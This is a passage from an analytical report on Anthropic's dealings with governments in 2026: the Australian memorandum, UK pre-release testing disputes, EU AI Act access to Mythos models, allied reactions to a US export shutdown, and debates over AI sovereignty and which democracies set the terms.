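The pledge may well be good business too. Researchers who learn to work with Claude on a federal project are likely to want it afterward, and so might their agencies. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbyists discussed funding for the Genesis Mission in the second quarter, so the company was raising the subject of public money for a program it also supports with its own. The pledge is therefore not simply a gift, though this practice is legal and many firms do the same.

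The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency was among those that stopped working with Claude after Trump's February post. Now that Judge Lin has blocked Trump's ban, Anthropic's large contribution to one of the department's main projects gives its officials a reason to resume that work.

### What Cuéllar has done in Washington since August

Few, if any, actions in Washington since August are documented as Cuéllar's own. Amodei signed the accord, and the company's lawyers asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. The decision to approve the plan for the 2028 candidates falls within Cuéllar's area, but the job description quoted by Forlini does not establish who made it. In a late September profile, Pho described him as having been on his way to becoming AI's global diplomat before Anthropic existed, which is a judgment about his career, not his first weeks in the job.

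He may still have been active. Anthropic said he would be "finding common cause with heads of state and policy leaders", and most such conversations are private. They might not appear in the lobbying filings either, because a company generally has to list an employee as a lobbyist only if the person spends at least a fifth of their working time lobbying. An executive with a worldwide job could easily spend less than that.

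Cuéllar therefore deserves neither credit for the friendlier mood at the White House in September nor blame for the court defeat that month. Trump had already softened toward Anthropic in June, when Cuéllar was still a trustee, and Commerce withdrew its controls five weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment. The judges had heard the court case in May. The deadlines of 31 December and 31 January are among the first for public commitments to the administration to fall while he is in charge of government relations.

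## Dealings with governments outside the United States

Abroad, Anthropic mostly deals with governments that want more of its technology and worry about losing access to it. It makes agreements with public bodies to study and test models together, and gives some agencies and critical industries early access to its most powerful models. It also offers investment in offices and data centers, and tries to influence new rules. In return, it hopes for customers, places to build, and governments that are receptive to its views.

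Most of this was under way before Cuéllar took charge in August. The hardest problem he inherited is that the US government can cut off the access Anthropic offers to other countries.

### The memorandum with Australia

Dario Amodei went to Canberra on 1 April 2026 to sign a memorandum of understanding with Australia. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, signed for the government. The Australian Government (2026) published the full text, which is short and mostly describes what Anthropic hopes to do.

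The two sides intend to hold technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute. They also plan to use Anthropic's Economic Index, its research on how people use Claude, to study AI's effects on mining, farming, health care and finance. Anthropic will "explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and work with its universities, and intends to give local firms and researchers some access to its infrastructure. Anthropic's firmest promise is to run its Australian operations in line with the government's expectations for data centers.

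Australia promises very little in the memorandum. The document gives Anthropic no advantage in procurement, grants or regulation, and leaves Australia free to make similar deals with Anthropic's rivals. It is also "not intended to have legal effect", so Australia could not sue if Anthropic stopped talking to the safety institute.

Anthropic described the deal in firmer terms than the memorandum uses. It said it would share findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations, neither of which the memorandum explicitly mentions. It also announced AUD$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions for work on diagnosing and treating disease and on computer science. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) compared the safety work to Anthropic's arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain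 and Japan.

Amodei also used the trip to call for a copyright deal that "works for everyone", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, Australia Agree To AI Safety Rules*. The memorandum doesn't cover copyright, but the issue matters a great deal to Anthropic because it trains models on other people's writing.

The safety work started slowly because Anthropic's main partner, Australia's AI Safety Institute, was so new. The Australian Government was still setting up the institute on 25 May, according to its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which also describes a separate agreement with Britain to share information and testing methods.

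Information Age reported that Australian security agencies got a preview version of Mythos around the end of May. They lost access about two weeks later, when the US export control directive took effect, and still had not regained it in early July, after Fable was publicly available again. The memorandum does not promise continued access to any model.

### Testing in Britain

Britain has the more developed testing relationship with Anthropic and, as Taylor notes, its own memorandum with the company. Britain's AI Security Institute examines advanced models, often before their release. In April it reported that the preview version of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Such work gives Anthropic skilled testers and Britain an early warning.

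But the institute depends on companies to volunteer their models. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although comparable American organizations had access, according to a summary in The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper called it the first time a developer had withheld a major model. Anthropic gave no public reason. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined again with another model later that month, and that OpenAI looked likely to do the same.

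A likely explanation came out in October. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but had since dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is less certain that the request explains the first refusal, because OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September. The request may have come later, or OpenAI may have ignored it.

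Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). But Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on voluntary participation "has no teeth", and wanted testing to be compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Britain should not build a strategy around the institute for more than the next two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

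McBride's objection also applies to Newton-Rex's remedy. If Parliament required testing before release and Washington forbade that testing, Anthropic could obey both only by keeping the model out of Britain. An agreement between the two governments would work better than a British law alone.

In October Britain was preparing to push for international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, and that Britain would pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20.

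### The European Union's stronger hand

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That maximum is far higher than the one under California's SB 53.

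Before August, the EU had trouble getting access to Mythos. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. Meanwhile, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI had former British chancellor George Osborne write to the Commission offering access to its own new model.

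At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on how to keep the model secure. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, another difficult question was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

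ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after the offer. It got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is not entirely fair to Anthropic, because for 18 days of those three months the export control directive barred the company from giving ENISA the model without a licence. In September, ENISA got only Mythos 5, not the newer 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

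The Next Web treated this as an early test of the AI Act, but ENISA does not enforce the act, and Anthropic had offered access before the Commission's powers took effect. The threat of those powers may still have sped up the talks, though the Commission has not said whether it did. Its AI Office started enforcement with only 36 people, so it may prefer to negotiate with developers.

### How other countries reacted to the June shutdown

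Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave one of the calmer reactions. Two days after the shutdown, he said that nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", according to Fortune (2026). He wanted Canada to build more of its own technology and use a wider range of suppliers.

Others were angrier. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. In France, Gabriel Attal called Anthropic "their Strait of Hormuz", after the shipping route Iran can close, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026).

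Allies had particular reason to feel let down, because many had spent months arranging access to Mythos for ministries, banks and companies. The directive exempted none of them, not even the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* compared the directive to Congress's decision in 1946 to end nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had shared its own early research during the war. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown it could build a bomb without American help. Allies that take this history seriously will want their own frontier models, even if only to strengthen their bargaining position.

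White House spokesman Kush Desai presented the directive differently, saying the administration was balancing innovation against security concerns that "affect both the United States and our allies", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). If Fable could have given attackers a powerful weapon, British hospitals were among the likely targets, and taking it offline protected them too. But the administration did not consult the allies it said it was protecting. Theodore Christakis, writing for IAPP, rejected the idea that the directive was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, but objected that it sorted people by nationality instead of by the threat they posed, and so did not cover American cybercriminals.

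Gartner, a technology research firm, told customers to plan for "unpredictable government interventions" as well as failures by the supplier.

### What they did next

Governments have so far talked about independence more than they have achieved it. The EU's main plan, which came nine days before the shutdown, aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. It assumes about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centers and software over a decade, but the Commission has not decided who will pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong test of European control, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

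Austria instead tried to attract leading AI laboratories to the EU. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, observed that Europe's much-mocked rules now looked attractively stable, but doubted that they could replace American computing power. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool its computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

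Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, questioned whether Europe needs to match American models. She argued that catching up may not be worth it if smaller models that use less electricity are only a few percentage points worse. This makes sense for a hospital summarizing patient notes but is less convincing for a cybersecurity agency, because an attacker with a slightly better model may find a flaw that the agency's model missed.

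Chinese models are the quickest alternative, since anyone can download some of them and run them without permission from Beijing or Washington. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of these was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) predicts that governments will build their own tools, possibly on Chinese code, which would run counter to the American policy aim of keeping China behind.

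### Can Anthropic offer dependable access?

If a hospital group in Toronto had relied on Fable 5 to summarize patient records in June, it would have lost the service even if the model ran in a Canadian data center, because the directive covered Canadian users wherever the servers were.

A copy of the model on the hospital's own machines would have been harder to switch off. But Anthropic does not give ordinary customers the weights, and the US government can restrict their export to Canada. The hospital's best protection was a second model that it had already tested. One of Anthropic's older models would have worked in June because they stayed online, but a broader order could stop them too, and a rival American model carries the same risk.

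Anthropic cannot guarantee foreign governments access to Claude, because it cannot promise to disobey the Commerce Department. It can promise to keep older models running, warn customers when the law allows, and help them switch. Cuéllar should explain this to any foreign minister who asks for a guarantee, even though it makes Claude harder to sell.

Cuéllar may be able to do more for foreign customers in Washington than abroad. The Commerce Department showed that it can write exemptions when it partially cleared Mythos 5 in June. A standing exemption for allied governments, hospitals and utilities would be worth more to them than any promise from Anthropic. A later administration could withdraw the exemption, but it would probably warn its allies first.

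### Which democracies?

Cuéllar said that democracies "must set the terms" for AI but did not name the countries he meant. Amodei's September plan suggests that Anthropic would bring China into the discussion late. Some countries are harder to classify, such as Singapore, which is among Lagodinsky's proposed partners but has been governed by one party since independence.

The phrase also implies that democracies want the same thing. In June, an elected American government cut off users in dozens of other democracies. Anthropic itself refused the terms the Pentagon tried to set for Claude, although the Pentagon answers to an elected president. A more consistent version of Cuéllar's position would be that legislatures should set the terms by law and courts should check officials who overreach. This interpretation fits his career and Amodei's request for a statutory process, but the announcement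 does not spell it out.

Anthropic's business does not follow the principle strictly either. The company refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, but in July 2025 WIRED reported on a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states. He admitted that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. Two months later, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority, the sovereign wealth fund of a monarchy, among its investors.

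Anthropic argues that an investor does not set terms. The founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the directors between them, so Qatar gets a share of any profits but little control. That is a reasonable answer about who governs the technology, but it does not address the complaint that an undemocratic government will get richer from it, which Amodei conceded.

Other critics object to American leadership even if it is democratic. Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that he did not want a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world". Wachter said that talk of a race "plays into the hands of the people that are developing those technologies". Neither was responding to Cuéllar, but his statement is open to both objections because he also called Anthropic the most consequential place to shape this work. People in countries such as Canada or India might reasonably prefer a parliament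 to have that influence.

### Cuéllar and the former general counsel

In August Anthropic appointed a new general counsel and moved her predecessor into a role that Law360 described as "coordinating with international governments". The company has published little about what the role involves. A lawyer would be useful in talks like those with ENISA, which centred on the terms of access, and in dealing with the European Commission, which can now demand models and impose fines.

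Cuéllar's own work abroad is even harder to trace, with no well-documented foreign visit, meeting or speech by him for the company between August and early December. Amodei had signed the Australian memorandum before Cuéllar arrived. ENISA got Mythos 5 about a month after his appointment, after talks that began in the spring. The US government's change of position on British testing is the kind of result his job is meant to produce, but nobody has publicly credited him with it.
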